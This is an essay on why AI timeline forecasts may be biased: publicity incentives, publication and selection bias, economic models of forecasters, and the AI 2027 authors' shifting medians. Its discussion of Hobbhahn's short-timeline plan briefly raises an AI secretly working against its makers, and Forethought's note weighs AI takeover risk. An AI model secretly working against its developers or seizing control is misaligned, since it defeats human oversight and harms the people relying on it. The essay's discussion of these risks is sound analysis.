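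Hinton was talking about the time left to act, not when the harm would come, so he will not strictly have been wrong if 2027 passes without a law or a disaster. Most people probably won't remember the difference. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, told a panel that safety advocates already have a "crying wolf problem" because people are starting to discount their predictions. One defence is that advocates have rarely predicted a catastrophe by a date that has since passed. Some did propose strict rules for models that turned out to be harmless, but a precaution can be sensible even if nothing goes wrong.

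Suppose, as a made-up example, that an advocate thinks there is a 20% chance that dangerous AI will arrive by the end of 2028, but tells everyone that it probably will. She gets twice as much attention until then, and half as much afterwards if she turns out to be wrong. On average, the attention she has when it matters is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 of what she would have had by being honest, so the exaggeration hurts her cause. With these numbers, exaggerating helps only if she thinks the chance is between one in three and one in two. Below that range she loses attention on average, and above it she can honestly say that dangerous AI will probably arrive by then.

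The example leaves out some factors that make alarm more attractive. A law passed in a panic usually stays in force after the panic ends, and an advocate who cares more about attention now than about her cause may not mind losing credibility later. The example also assumes that the public punishes only wrong predictions. In a 2023 discussion among effective altruists, one participant doubted there would be much backlash even if transformative AI was twenty or thirty years away, because AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033. The reaction to GPT-5 suggests this was too optimistic. Although AI was improving about as fast as before, officials treated a disappointing product as proof that the warnings had been wrong.

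People who say that AI progress is stalling run less risk of being proved wrong than people who forecast AGI by 2027, because they seldom give a date by which they would admit their mistake and can repeat every year that "AI is hitting a wall."

Holly Elmore, who leads the protest group PauseAI US, thinks advocates should mostly stop arguing about when AI will become dangerous. She thinks it has been clear for years that the risk is too high and too close, and that a pause is a good idea whether AI develops faster or slower than expected. She says she has seen people give up promising projects that might not have their full effect until 2029 and spend months looking for quicker ones, which are usually worse. She also argues that precise forecasts frighten newcomers and lead opponents to quibble over the model instead of addressing the danger. One person who disagreed replied that most powerful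 people do not yet believe AI could soon become dangerous, and that careful forecasts had persuaded some of them, including people in government.

Elmore's position still depends on some view of pace. Few people would support a pause if they were sure that dangerous AI was a century away, and "too close" is a rough timeline. But she needs only a substantial chance of danger in the coming years, so she gains little by claiming 2027 rather than "possibly this decade". A campaigner like her has less reason to bias a forecast than someone advocating a policy that works only if the date is near, such as a short-lived ban on chip sales.

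### Planning for early dates and predicting them

A researcher may spend all his time preparing for powerful AI in 2027, even though he thinks 2035 is more likely, because an early arrival would leave the least time to prepare. To an outsider, he looks just like a colleague who expects powerful AI in 2027, since both write about that year. A journalist could easily quote either as a forecaster of imminent AGI.

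Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote *What's the short timeline plan?* when 2027 was two to three years away. He asked what an AI company should do if it expected to have an AI by 2027 that could replace one of its top researchers and was unwilling to delay by more than three months. He thought the company had to at least stop anyone from stealing the model and make sure that the first AI to speed up safety research was not secretly working against its makers. He argued that people with later forecasts should still want a plan if they gave such a date at least a 10% chance. He said these early dates were his own median forecast, which he based partly on forecasts by AI companies. He noted that the companies had some incentive to overstate their progress, but that people who had left them, such as Kokotajlo, still expected the same.

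The 10% argument does not depend on Hobbhahn's median forecast. If he moved it to 2032, a company would still need a plan for 2027 as long as the earlier date remained reasonably likely. Ryan Greenblatt similarly thinks it matters little whether someone's median is six or fifteen years away, but that a rise from 20% to 50% in the chance of fully automated AI research within three years should change what people do.

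It is also uncertain whether preparing for the earliest dates does the most good. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, separates how likely a date is from how much a given effort would achieve if that date were correct. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It accepts the usual arguments for focusing on 2027, which are that few people will have worked on the danger by then and that the risk of AI seizing control is higher. But it argues that with more time, safety groups can grow, researchers can understand the problem better, and governments are more likely to respond sensibly.

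Forethought also estimates that, if people kept control, the future would be 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, mainly because a sudden take-off makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Cutting the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore do as much good as cutting it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 world. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start now may well manage the larger cut, but that donors probably cannot, because new projects take time to set up and could not absorb tens of billions of dollars by 2027. Recruiting students and supporting candidates for junior political office are useful mainly in the later worlds. Work on improving the future in other ways, such as preventing coups that use AI, probably matters most if there are more than ten years left.

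These estimates are guesses, but they weaken the assumption that anyone worried about AI should act as if it were about to arrive. The funder in the earlier example, who saw a 20% chance of early arrival, should prioritise that scenario only if a grant would do more than four times as much good in it as it would if AI arrived later. Forethought's reasoning makes a ratio that large doubtful for many grants. A safety organisation that asks for money because there is "no time left" therefore needs to show both that early arrival is plausible and that it can use the money quickly.

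Someone whose confident forecast of 2027 fails can say in 2028 that he was only planning for the worst case, not predicting it. Critics can reasonably ask whether he gave a probability at the time, and whether he would have accepted a bet at those odds. Hobbhahn could not use that excuse, because he put his median in writing.

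## Which forecasts get made, published and noticed

Hobbhahn's median is public because he wrote an article that depended on it. Most people with an opinion about when AI will match human abilities never publish it, and those who do are not a random sample. Suppose that ten out of a hundred researchers expect human-level AI within five years and the rest expect it later. If five of the ten publish their forecasts but only nine of the ninety do, 36% of the fourteen published forecasts will predict human-level AI within five years, although only 10% of the researchers expect it. A critic who noticed the difference might well suspect a campaign, even though nobody in the example lied or took money.

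### Why early dates are more likely to reach print

*Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, by the research project AI Impacts, gives five reasons to expect published forecasts to be skewed toward early dates. One is that people tend to publish what they think others don't already believe, so a book predicting that AI will arrive very soon, or never, has more to offer a publisher than one predicting that it will arrive about when everyone expects. Another is that someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write about its consequences than someone who expects it in a hundred. Publishers probably also prefer the more worrying book.

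People who collect predictions can also introduce bias. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor made a bet about whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that it could pass for a human in conversation. Kurzweil thought this would happen and Kapor thought it would not, but researchers at MIRI entered only Kurzweil's forecast in a database of AI predictions. In another case, people seem to have answered a question about whether AI would come within seventy years, much later or never, and the database kept only the answers of "within seventy years".

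Someone who collects published forecasts carefully can correct errors like these, but can't correct for sceptics who never mention the subject. AI Impacts imagined ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the other five have no reason to. The median forecast in the books would therefore fall in the 2020s, although the median for all ten people is 2050.

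LeCun's sceptical claim that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence has no date, so it cannot appear on a chart of timelines as Kokotajlo's forecasts can. Some people who expect AI soon also avoid dates. In one online argument, a participant complained that a critic kept calling people who had expected AI in 2050 fools while claiming not to know when it would arrive. The participant thought this implied a forecast of about 2028 to 2030, which would prove less accurate than Cotra's explicit forecast if AI able to destroy humanity came after 2037.

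The fifth reason, that optimists are more likely to become experts, affects surveys too. The other four should matter much less, since people usually answer a survey simply because someone asked them, and they tend to agree before seeing the questions and to answer anonymously. AI Impacts therefore compared surveys with public statements and estimated, very roughly, that the median date in the statements was less than a decade earlier. That was a modest error when the typical forecast was several decades away. If it were still as large, it could account for most of the disagreement between someone who says 2027 and someone who says 2035.

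Newer figures allow only a crude comparison. In a survey reported by Campanella (2024), nearly 3,000 AI experts gave a 50% chance of AI that could beat humans at any cognitive task by 2047. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. The gap is sixteen to nineteen years, much more than AI Impacts found. But *AI 2027* is a single document that became famous partly because it forecast an early date, so using it is bound to exaggerate the difference between public statements and surveys. The survey and the scenario also defined their milestones differently, and the survey predates the acceleration of 2026. A fair test would compare many public statements with a survey from the same year about the same milestone.

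### Whether experts expect AI sooner because of what they know

People who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to study AI, and more likely still to work on AGI. AI Impacts looked for this effect in the MIRI database in *Selection bias from optimistic experts*. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median researcher elsewhere in AI, who expected it several decades sooner than people outside AI. AGI researchers and other AI researchers made 29 of the database's 41 public statements since 2000.

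Surveys cannot correct for the effect of who joins the field, because about 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded also questioned AI or AGI researchers. Comparing surveys with public statements does not reveal a bias they share, so the estimate of less than a decade leaves out most of that effect.

AI Impacts warned that AGI researchers may expect AI sooner partly because they understand it better, which could produce the same figures as bias. It treated the gaps as a rough upper limit on the bias, and noted that some of the difference probably arose because outsiders were too pessimistic. Finding out which explanation is right would require knowing what people believed before they joined the field, or waiting to see whose forecasts came true.

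*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) had reached a harsher conclusion from the same database. Stuart Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kaj Sotala at MIRI, two organisations worried about advanced AI, so their incentives should have favoured taking early predictions seriously. They reduced each of 95 predictions to a single year and found that experts were often fifty years apart. They argued that this was to be expected, since people become good at forecasting when they get quick feedback, and nobody had yet seen human-level AI arrive.

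Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. They had apparently used a column showing whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than, for example, a model, so Kurzweil and four others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong redid the breakdown by profession.

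| Who made the prediction | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but the professions clearly differ. He still thought everyone except the outsiders favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead. In the original 95 predictions, just over a third put AI 16 to 25 years away. A cynical explanation is that such a date is near enough to make forecasters' work seem important but too far away for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. That explanation does not fit today's short timelines, because people will still remember a 2027 forecast when its date arrives.

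### Predicting AI within one's own lifetime

Another old suspicion is that forecasters predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, named this the Maes–Garreau law, partly after Pattie Maes of MIT. Maes had reportedly collected public predictions of when people would upload their minds into computers, and found that the dates fell around each predictor's seventieth birthday, but nobody kept her data.

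Armstrong and Sotala tested the idea on 55 predictions whose authors' life expectancy they could estimate. Twelve of them (22%) fell within five years of the author's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the sixty years around those expected deaths, about 17% would have done so, so any effect is small. The spreadsheet error does not affect this test, which does not depend on who was an expert.

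AI Impacts ran a simpler check in *The Maes-Garreau Law*. If people expected AI to arrive at the end of their lives, old people would predict a much shorter wait than young people. The correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero, which AI Impacts took as evidence that wishful thinking does not strongly influence the predicted dates. It noted, however, that human-level AI would not directly save anyone from death, as uploading might, so the wish to avoid death may have had little effect on these forecasts. Neither test can detect the effects of money or influence, which can sway young forecasters as easily as old ones.

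### How publicity and reputation affect paid forecasters

Economists have better data on the forecasters whom banks, manufacturers and consultancies pay to predict economic growth. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) showed in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* that these forecasters may publish a wide range of predictions even if they privately agree. In their model, employers pay forecasters partly for accuracy and partly for publicity, which is shared among only those who predict the outcome correctly.

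The same reasoning can be applied to AI with made-up numbers. Suppose that 100 commentators all think there is an 80% chance that AI will improve next year at about its recent pace, a 10% chance that it will hit a wall and a 10% chance that it will reach AGI. Newspapers will give publicity worth $100,000, split equally among those who turn out to be right. If 98 commentators predict steady progress, each can expect 0.8 × $100,000 ÷ 98, or about $816. If one of the other two predicts a wall and the other predicts AGI, each can expect 0.1 × $100,000, or $10,000.

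Anyone who leaves the majority to join either of them can expect half of that, or $5,000, so people will keep switching until 80 predict steady progress, ten predict a wall and ten predict AGI. At that point everyone can expect $1,000. Paying for accuracy as well would reduce the spread. If an extreme forecast cost its author about $1,100 in expected fees, only about five commentators would end up at each extreme.

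Predicting "a wall now" is rewarded as much as predicting "AGI next year" in this example because the commentators think the two equally likely. If they thought a wall was three times as likely as AGI, three times as many of them would predict one. Publicity rewards people for standing out from the crowd, not necessarily for being alarming. The average of all the forecasts stays in the middle, so a reader who saw every forecast would not be misled, but a reader who saw only the ten predictions of AGI, or only the ten predictions of a wall, would be.

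Laster and colleagues tested their model on 1,197 forecasts of American growth that 129 firms and institutions gave to a newsletter between 1976 and 1995. Independent forecasters, who have the most to gain from publicity, differed from the consensus by 0.82 percentage points on average. Forecasters at industrial companies, which mainly want the figures for planning, differed by 0.37. The type of employer explained only about 10% of the variation in how far forecasters were from the consensus, and less than 1% of the variation in whether they were above or below it. The consensus was more accurate than 37 of the 38 forecasters with long records. By analogy, a commentator who sells a newsletter under his own name will probably make more unusual predictions about AI than a bank's analyst, but we can't infer from his job in which direction his predictions will differ from the consensus.

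The analogy is imperfect because growth figures come out every year, so newspapers can name a winner, while nobody will know for years who was right about AGI. Laster and colleagues mentioned an alternative that suits AI better, the "Rolodex hypothesis", named after the desktop card index. On this account, journalists who want a range of opinions keep the numbers of a dependable optimist and a dependable pessimist, so an extreme view brings publicity even if it never proves correct.

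If this is what happens, the same people should err in the same direction year after year. Marcus has warned of a wall since 2022, and Yudkowsky has warned of catastrophe for much longer, so both fit this pattern. But anyone with a settled opinion would also fit it, so consistency is weak evidence of an incentive.

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) distinguishes forecasters who compete in a contest from those who want a reputation for being well informed. Suppose that AI researchers generally expect AGI in 2040, and that one of them has private evidence that points to 2030 and deserves as much weight as the general opinion. Her honest forecast is the midpoint, 2035. In a contest that only the best forecast can win, she does better by announcing an earlier date, perhaps 2033, because fewer competitors would share the prize with her. If her evidence pointed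 to 2050, her honest forecast would be 2045, and she would do better in the contest by announcing a later date.

Concern for her reputation pulls the forecaster back towards the general opinion, which is that AGI will arrive in 2040. Suppose her audience assumes she is honest. If she announces her best guess of 2035, they will infer that her private evidence pointed to 2030. Once AGI arrives, they will judge her by how good that evidence was, so she wants them to think it pointed to 2035. To give that impression, she has to announce the middle of 2037, halfway between 2035 and 2040.

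Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that leaning towards the general opinion stops working, because the audience learns to expect it. In the long run, forecasters who care about their reputation give vaguer predictions than they could, but these do not lean towards the general opinion. An expert who says that AGI will come "in the next few decades" may be protecting his reputation by being vague.

They cited studies of economic forecasts in which people who predicted high figures tended to predict too high, as the contest model implies. More recently, *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* found that individuals revise their forecasts too much when news arrives, while the average forecast moves too little. But it found the same pattern among people who are not professional forecasters and presumably have no prize to win, so some of the exaggeration is probably ordinary overconfidence.

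Ottaviani and Sørensen also assumed that forecasters do not care what anyone does with their forecasts, but safety advocates want governments to act, and investors want other people to buy. Campaigners on either side may therefore have reasons to shade a forecast that are unrelated to standing out. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) later combined this kind of bias with contests and reputation in one model.

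### The title of *AI 2027* and the newspapers

*AI 2027*, the take-off scenario by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, became the best-known forecast of its kind partly because of its date. Scott Alexander helped with it, and it had its own animated website. Kokotajlo saw it as finishing the story in his 2021 post "What 2026 looks like", which held up fairly well.

On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's pace roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved somewhat later by the time they published, but the whole team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years. Kokotajlo told Lawfare's podcast that the scenario was "one of many possible futures" and that the real future would probably differ from it in many ways.

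One reader thought that authors with median forecasts of 2028 and 2031 should have set the story in 2029 or 2030, and found it slightly disingenuous to use the most likely year. One of the authors replied that using the most likely year was fine if they were open about it, and that rewriting a nearly finished draft for 2028 would have been a lot of work. Another reader asked whether they had honestly thought the timeline was so short or had wanted to scare people. Kokotajlo answered that he had honestly thought it was that short.

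His account fits the dates. He still gave 2027 as his median in January 2025, after finishing the draft, and moved to 2028 in February. The authors also said in a footnote on the front page that their medians were somewhat later than 2027. People trying to frighten the public with a date they did not believe would be unlikely to do that. But far more people read a title than a footnote, and one commenter defended the title by saying that the alternatives would have attracted less attention.

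Another participant thought that early forecasts deserved extra coverage because they require action now. A reader replied that early forecasts do not become popular for that reason, so the extra attention they get is unlikely to be the right amount. He suggested ignoring their popularity and then deciding how much weight they deserve. The participant largely agreed, and was keen to help anyone who wanted to write a similar scenario with a longer timeline.

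The difference between the mode and the medians caused trouble when Kokotajlo's forecast changed. In November 2025 he wrote that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. He explained, according to The Independent, that the group's timelines had already run past 2027 when the scenario came out and had since become slightly longer. By January the group had released a new forecasting model, and newspapers were reporting a retreat. The Irish Examiner opened *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* by saying that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The trade publication TechCentral.ie reported that Kokotajlo and his colleagues now expected AI to write software on its own in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence to arrive in 2034.

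Several of these reports compared the most likely year in the old scenario with medians from the new model. The most likely year and the median of a single forecast can be years apart, so this comparison can suggest a change even when the forecaster's opinion has stayed the same. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a delay of between two and three years, but comparing 2027 with 2034 suggested a delay of seven. Some newspapers also presented the dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, although the default setting used the assumptions of Lifland, who expected AGI several years later than Kokotajlo did.

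The forecasters complained about the coverage but admitted that they had not displayed their old medians or their new mode very prominently. They changed the website's default and added a paragraph to the scenario explaining that they had never been confident about 2027. One reader had worried about this months earlier. He thought most people treat a 10% chance of disaster as either nothing or a certainty, so the scenario would be forgotten by 2028 or become a reason to dismiss other warnings. The date that brought *AI 2027* its audience also made an ordinary revision look like a defeat, so someone interested only in publicity would have had reason to avoid it.

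### Colleagues, deference and secrecy

Lifland has said that in 2021, when his median was about 2060, he discounted the dates he heard from people in AI safety because he thought they were biased towards short timelines or had joined the field because of them. AI Impacts' findings would have supported that discount. The following year he wrote that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on two standard tests, and he moved his median about ten years earlier. The people whose dates he discounted had been closer to the truth about the pace of progress, though his discount may have been reasonable.

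In 2024 Lifland moved his median earlier again. He later wrote that he had forgotten exactly why, but thought it was at least partly because he had been spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. He was right to listen if those people gave him evidence he lacked, but not if he merely got used to hearing early dates. It also matters where they got their views, since five people who all learned theirs from Kokotajlo should count as roughly one opinion. Forgetting the reason is not a good sign, because an argument that moves a forecast by several years ought to be memorable. But someone managing his reputation would not have volunteered that he forgot. Lifland also influenced Kokotajlo, who in early 2025 moved his own date later, mainly, he said, because of an argument developed by Lifland and a colleague.

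Lifland is probably not unusual. In the discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the former Berkeley researcher who had defended Coefficient Giving said that some communities deferred heavily to its views, more out of respect for its thinking than because of its money. He said that rationalists, the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, deferred to Yudkowsky for similar reasons, and that both groups underestimated how much they deferred. If he is right, agreement about AI within either group is considerably weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people who had reached their views independently.

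Social pressure has not always favoured short timelines. Another participant remembered a private talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Coefficient Giving or advised it. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted that the audience keep this confidential. They feared that if they spoke openly, others would conclude that AI was important enough to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous. At least some members of the movement therefore seem to have worried about the recruitment effect that Landau-Taylor accused it of ignoring. This account rests on one person's memory, and he would not name the speakers. If he is right, safety advocates were more concerned about early arrival in 2018 than the public record suggests.

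People can also keep quiet to seem respectable. A reader of Yudkowsky's complaint about Coefficient Giving's late dates might suspect its staff of this. The former Berkeley researcher agreed that Cotra's report had put transformative AI too late, mainly because it did not account for AI speeding up research before then. He pointed out that Coefficient Giving had corrected this in a later report by Tom Davidson, published two months after ChatGPT's release. A cynic might think the funder had held the report back until short timelines became acceptable. The researcher replied that such reports took more than a year to write and review, and that a large, badly run organisation could not have noticed the change in mood, reversed its policy and finished the report within two months.

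That is a good argument that nobody suppressed Davidson's report, but it is weaker evidence about people who never wrote down a short timeline because they expected colleagues to find it embarrassing or found the subject unhelpful. The researcher himself thought discussing timelines often polarised people and wasted time, and preferred to avoid it where he could.

The balance of these pressures has probably changed. In 2018, a safety researcher who expected AGI within ten years had reasons to keep that forecast private, but by 2025 it could make him famous. Between those years, the dates people gave publicly probably moved earlier by more than their private opinions did.

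## How safety-focused forecasters revised their dates after signs of a slowdown

Pressure from donors, journalists or colleagues ought to make people reluctant to give up a short timeline. Several safety-focused forecasters kept publishing dates as AI progress seemed to slow in 2025 and then sped up in 2026, so readers can check how reluctant they were.

### Why an honest forecast moves both ways

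Suppose a researcher gives a 40% chance that AI will do all AI research by the end of 2028. She thinks there is a one-in-four chance that surprisingly fast progress over the coming year will raise her estimate to 70%. Otherwise she will lower it to 30%. Her expected estimate a year from now is 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%, the same as today's. The two must match, because if she expected to be at 50% in a year, she would already have grounds for saying 50% today. An honest forecaster therefore cannot expect her estimate to rise or fall on average.

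A long run of revisions in one direction is suspicious. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, five in a row would go the same way about one time in sixteen. But when dozens of people publish forecasts, a few will have such runs by luck. People also tend to absorb a big surprise in several small steps, which is a mistake but doesn't require an ulterior motive.

The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, but forecasters mostly publish medians, which can move later even when a forecaster has not changed her mind. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in any given year has a median about six and a half years away. If AGI has not arrived a year later, her median is still six and a half years away, so her median date is now a year later. A forecaster at the AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data should usually make a forecast more certain,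 but that signs of slower progress might make it less certain by spreading the probability over more distant years.

Readers of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, argued over changes to forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith. Their reports for Coefficient Giving had put transformative AI at about 2050 and the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. Both later revised their estimates in the direction opinion was moving. Cotra had said that her changes came mostly from thinking and talking to people rather than from events, so one reader saw no reason for them to match the shift in opinion. The reader suspected that social pressure had produced the reassuring figures in the first place.

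Alexander replied that Cotra had little choice because she relied on the only study available of how fast AI methods were improving. The reader answered that she had listed about five changes in her revision, none of which simply raised the estimated rate of improvement, so she could have reached an earlier date the first time. The reader also conceded that both revisions came before ChatGPT, when opinion shifted most, and that the suspicion was "worryingly difficult" to disprove. Revisions are much easier to judge when forecasters give dated reasons for them.

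### The AI Futures Project's medians to January 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) is the best record of such revisions. It lists Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's median forecasts for the arrival of AGI, which they define as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Basis or stated reason |
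| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | About 2070 | Inferred later from the 30% chance he gave to 2040 on Metaculus, a public forecasting site |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Inferred from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | His date for a "point of no return" |
| August 2021 | 2029 | None recorded |
| December 2022 | 2027 | None recorded; he had joined OpenAI that year |
| February 2025 | 2028 | An argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gap between passing tests and doing real work; the pretraining slowdown |
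| August 2025 | End of 2029 | Better forecasting models; slightly slower progress than expected |
| November 2025 | 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Published after the group's new forecasting model |

| Date of forecast | Lifland's median | Basis or stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 2060 | Discounted the dates he heard from people in AI safety |
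| July 2022 | 2050 | Unexpectedly fast progress on two standard tests |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Forgotten; probably faster progress, such as GPT-4, and perhaps Cotra's revision |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Forgotten; partly time spent with people who had shorter timelines |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from the group's model; high scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Two versions of the model, which gave 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder |
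| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model; a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |

Kokotajlo moved his date earlier four times in a row, then later four times in a row. Lifland moved his earlier five times in a row and later twice, and in January 2026 his date was the start of 2035, practically unchanged. Lifland's five moves earlier in a row should raise suspicion, and the reasons for two of them are the weakest in either table. But he had started at 2060, and AI improved much faster in those years than he had expected.

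Kokotajlo's oldest figures deserve little weight. The group inferred the first two from his answers to another question, and a point of no return would presumably come before AGI, so part of his shift from 2050 to 2030 may reflect a change in the milestone he was forecasting. He has recalled changing each assumption he disagreed with in the spreadsheet behind Cotra's report and getting a median of about 2030. A critic asked why, if the same method could give either 2030 or 2050, he did not admit that his intuition had come first. Kokotajlo replied that playing with the model had changed his intuitions.

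The moves towards later dates are better documented. In February 2025, Kokotajlo thought events like the pretraining slowdown were probably why he had found Lifland and Jurkovic's argument convincing. He was therefore counting the reports of late 2024 against his own forecast within about three months. Following his peers would have moved his dates earlier at that point. Wiblin writes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* that short timelines swept the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and that sentiment did not turn until the second half of the year.

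In July 2025, Jurkovic lengthened his median forecast for AI that could automate more than 95% of remote jobs from about three years to about four. *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025), FutureSearch's check on the AI 2027 forecasters, quotes him on the change. FutureSearch had worked on the forecast with them, but had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as they did. It took the later dates as light evidence that it had been right, and admitted that it had chosen its quotations selectively. It also pointed out that if a take-off came in 2029 or 2032, the others would still have been closer than FutureSearch.

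### titotal's critique and the authors' corrections

In mid-2025, a pseudonymous critic called titotal published the most detailed critique of the mathematics behind *AI 2027*. One part of the timelines model extrapolated METR's time horizons and gave a 45% chance that their growth was "superexponential", meaning each doubling takes less time than the one before. This assumption strongly affects the forecast, because if the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time, the horizon becomes infinite after five years. titotal argued that the assumption had no empirical support and that the choice of curve was arbitrary.

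Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the assumption was reasonable for long tasks, since an AI that could do 100-year tasks would probably find 1,000-year tasks only a little harder, whereas an AI might struggle to go from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. They accepted that they had no data on tasks that long, and that without the assumption a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 became much less likely, though still more than 10% likely. They also argued that theirs was the least bad model available, and that publishing a flawed model was better than leaving people to guess where the dates came from.

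In response to titotal's critique, they dropped one argument for superexponential growth, said it was plausible that RE-Bench did not belong in the model, and agreed that a graph they had circulated on social media did not represent the model's typical path to a superhuman coder in 2027. They paid titotal $500. They first replied that the critique would not significantly change their overall median, but Lifland later added that the resulting corrections might well do so. In July he moved his own median to a date two years later, partly because of corrections to the model.

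Another reader thought the authors had tuned the technical details to fit their intuitions, and remarked that the forecast had at least turned out to be "good propaganda". Lifland answered that he had tried not to do this but "probably implicitly did to some extent", and that the number of adjustable assumptions was a reason to distrust the forecast. He was also reluctant to add a prominent warning about those assumptions because outsiders might conclude that the forecast was useless, and he wondered whether this reluctance was motivated reasoning.

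This exchange contains the best direct evidence that the group's wish to be taken seriously affected how it presented its work. The group also admitted this publicly, rewarded the critic and moved its dates in the direction he had suggested.

### How the authors graded *AI 2027*

Lifland told AXRP that vague scenarios are more likely to come true, but that he saw value in making specific claims even when each was unlikely. Specific claims can also be checked, and the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, a development predicted to take two years would take about three.

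AI 2027 had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion several months later than predicted. The prediction of how much AI was speeding up AI research scored very low, but one of the graders explained in the newsletter Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they now thought they had set the starting level too high. Time horizons had grown at only 66% of the speed shown in the graph that titotal had criticised, but at 104% of the speed of a typical path in the actual model.

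The forecasters could have reported a better result, since the mean of all the individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. They preferred a lower figure because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which they thought was weaker evidence about AI's abilities. Someone who wanted to defend the scenario could easily have justified a higher figure.

In August 2026 they graded the scenario again and estimated that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of its predicted speed. This time they left out some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. That makes sense for measuring the current pace, but it also removed a known miss. They partly made up for this by criticising the scenario's section on mid-2026. In that section, China's government concentrates its AI companies' efforts and rushes to acquire computing power, neither of which seemed to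 have happened.

### The revisions of 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) appeared on 2 April with the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" It moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, an AI that a leading company would give up all its human programmers to keep, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their AGI medians also moved about a year and a half earlier.

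One reason was that METR's revised test suite showed faster growth, which the latest models continued. Kokotajlo now estimated that time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. The group also mentioned the rapid growth in sales of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that some AI company researchers were standing by even earlier dates. It said it gave those opinions little weight, as it should, since the researchers' employers gain from such talk.

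Another reason was Kokotajlo's judgement about how capable an automated coder would need to be. He had assumed it would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, but he cut this to one year because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, a new Anthropic model. With horizons doubling every four months, a threefold increase takes a little over six months, so this judgement may account for about a third of his move. Nobody can check whether one year is the right figure, so if motivated reasoning affected the April revision, it most likely did so here.

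By August the AI Futures Project had found methods that depended less on such guesses, and it described its timelines as slightly shorter but not much changed. Its preferred method starts from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, and assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder around May 2028.

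Kokotajlo could have defended an earlier date, about May 2027, based on two estimates. Anthropic's employees had reported an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey, and the group's corrected estimate from such surveys was a doubling time of about three and a half months. He assumed slower progress because employees probably exaggerate and because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt thought the doubling time was longer.

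He was also somewhat reassured that three different methods gave nearly the same answer, although he had chosen the assumptions for all three. The authors acknowledged that they might have favoured their existing views without noticing. They had tried not to look at the results while choosing their assumptions, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he chose his.

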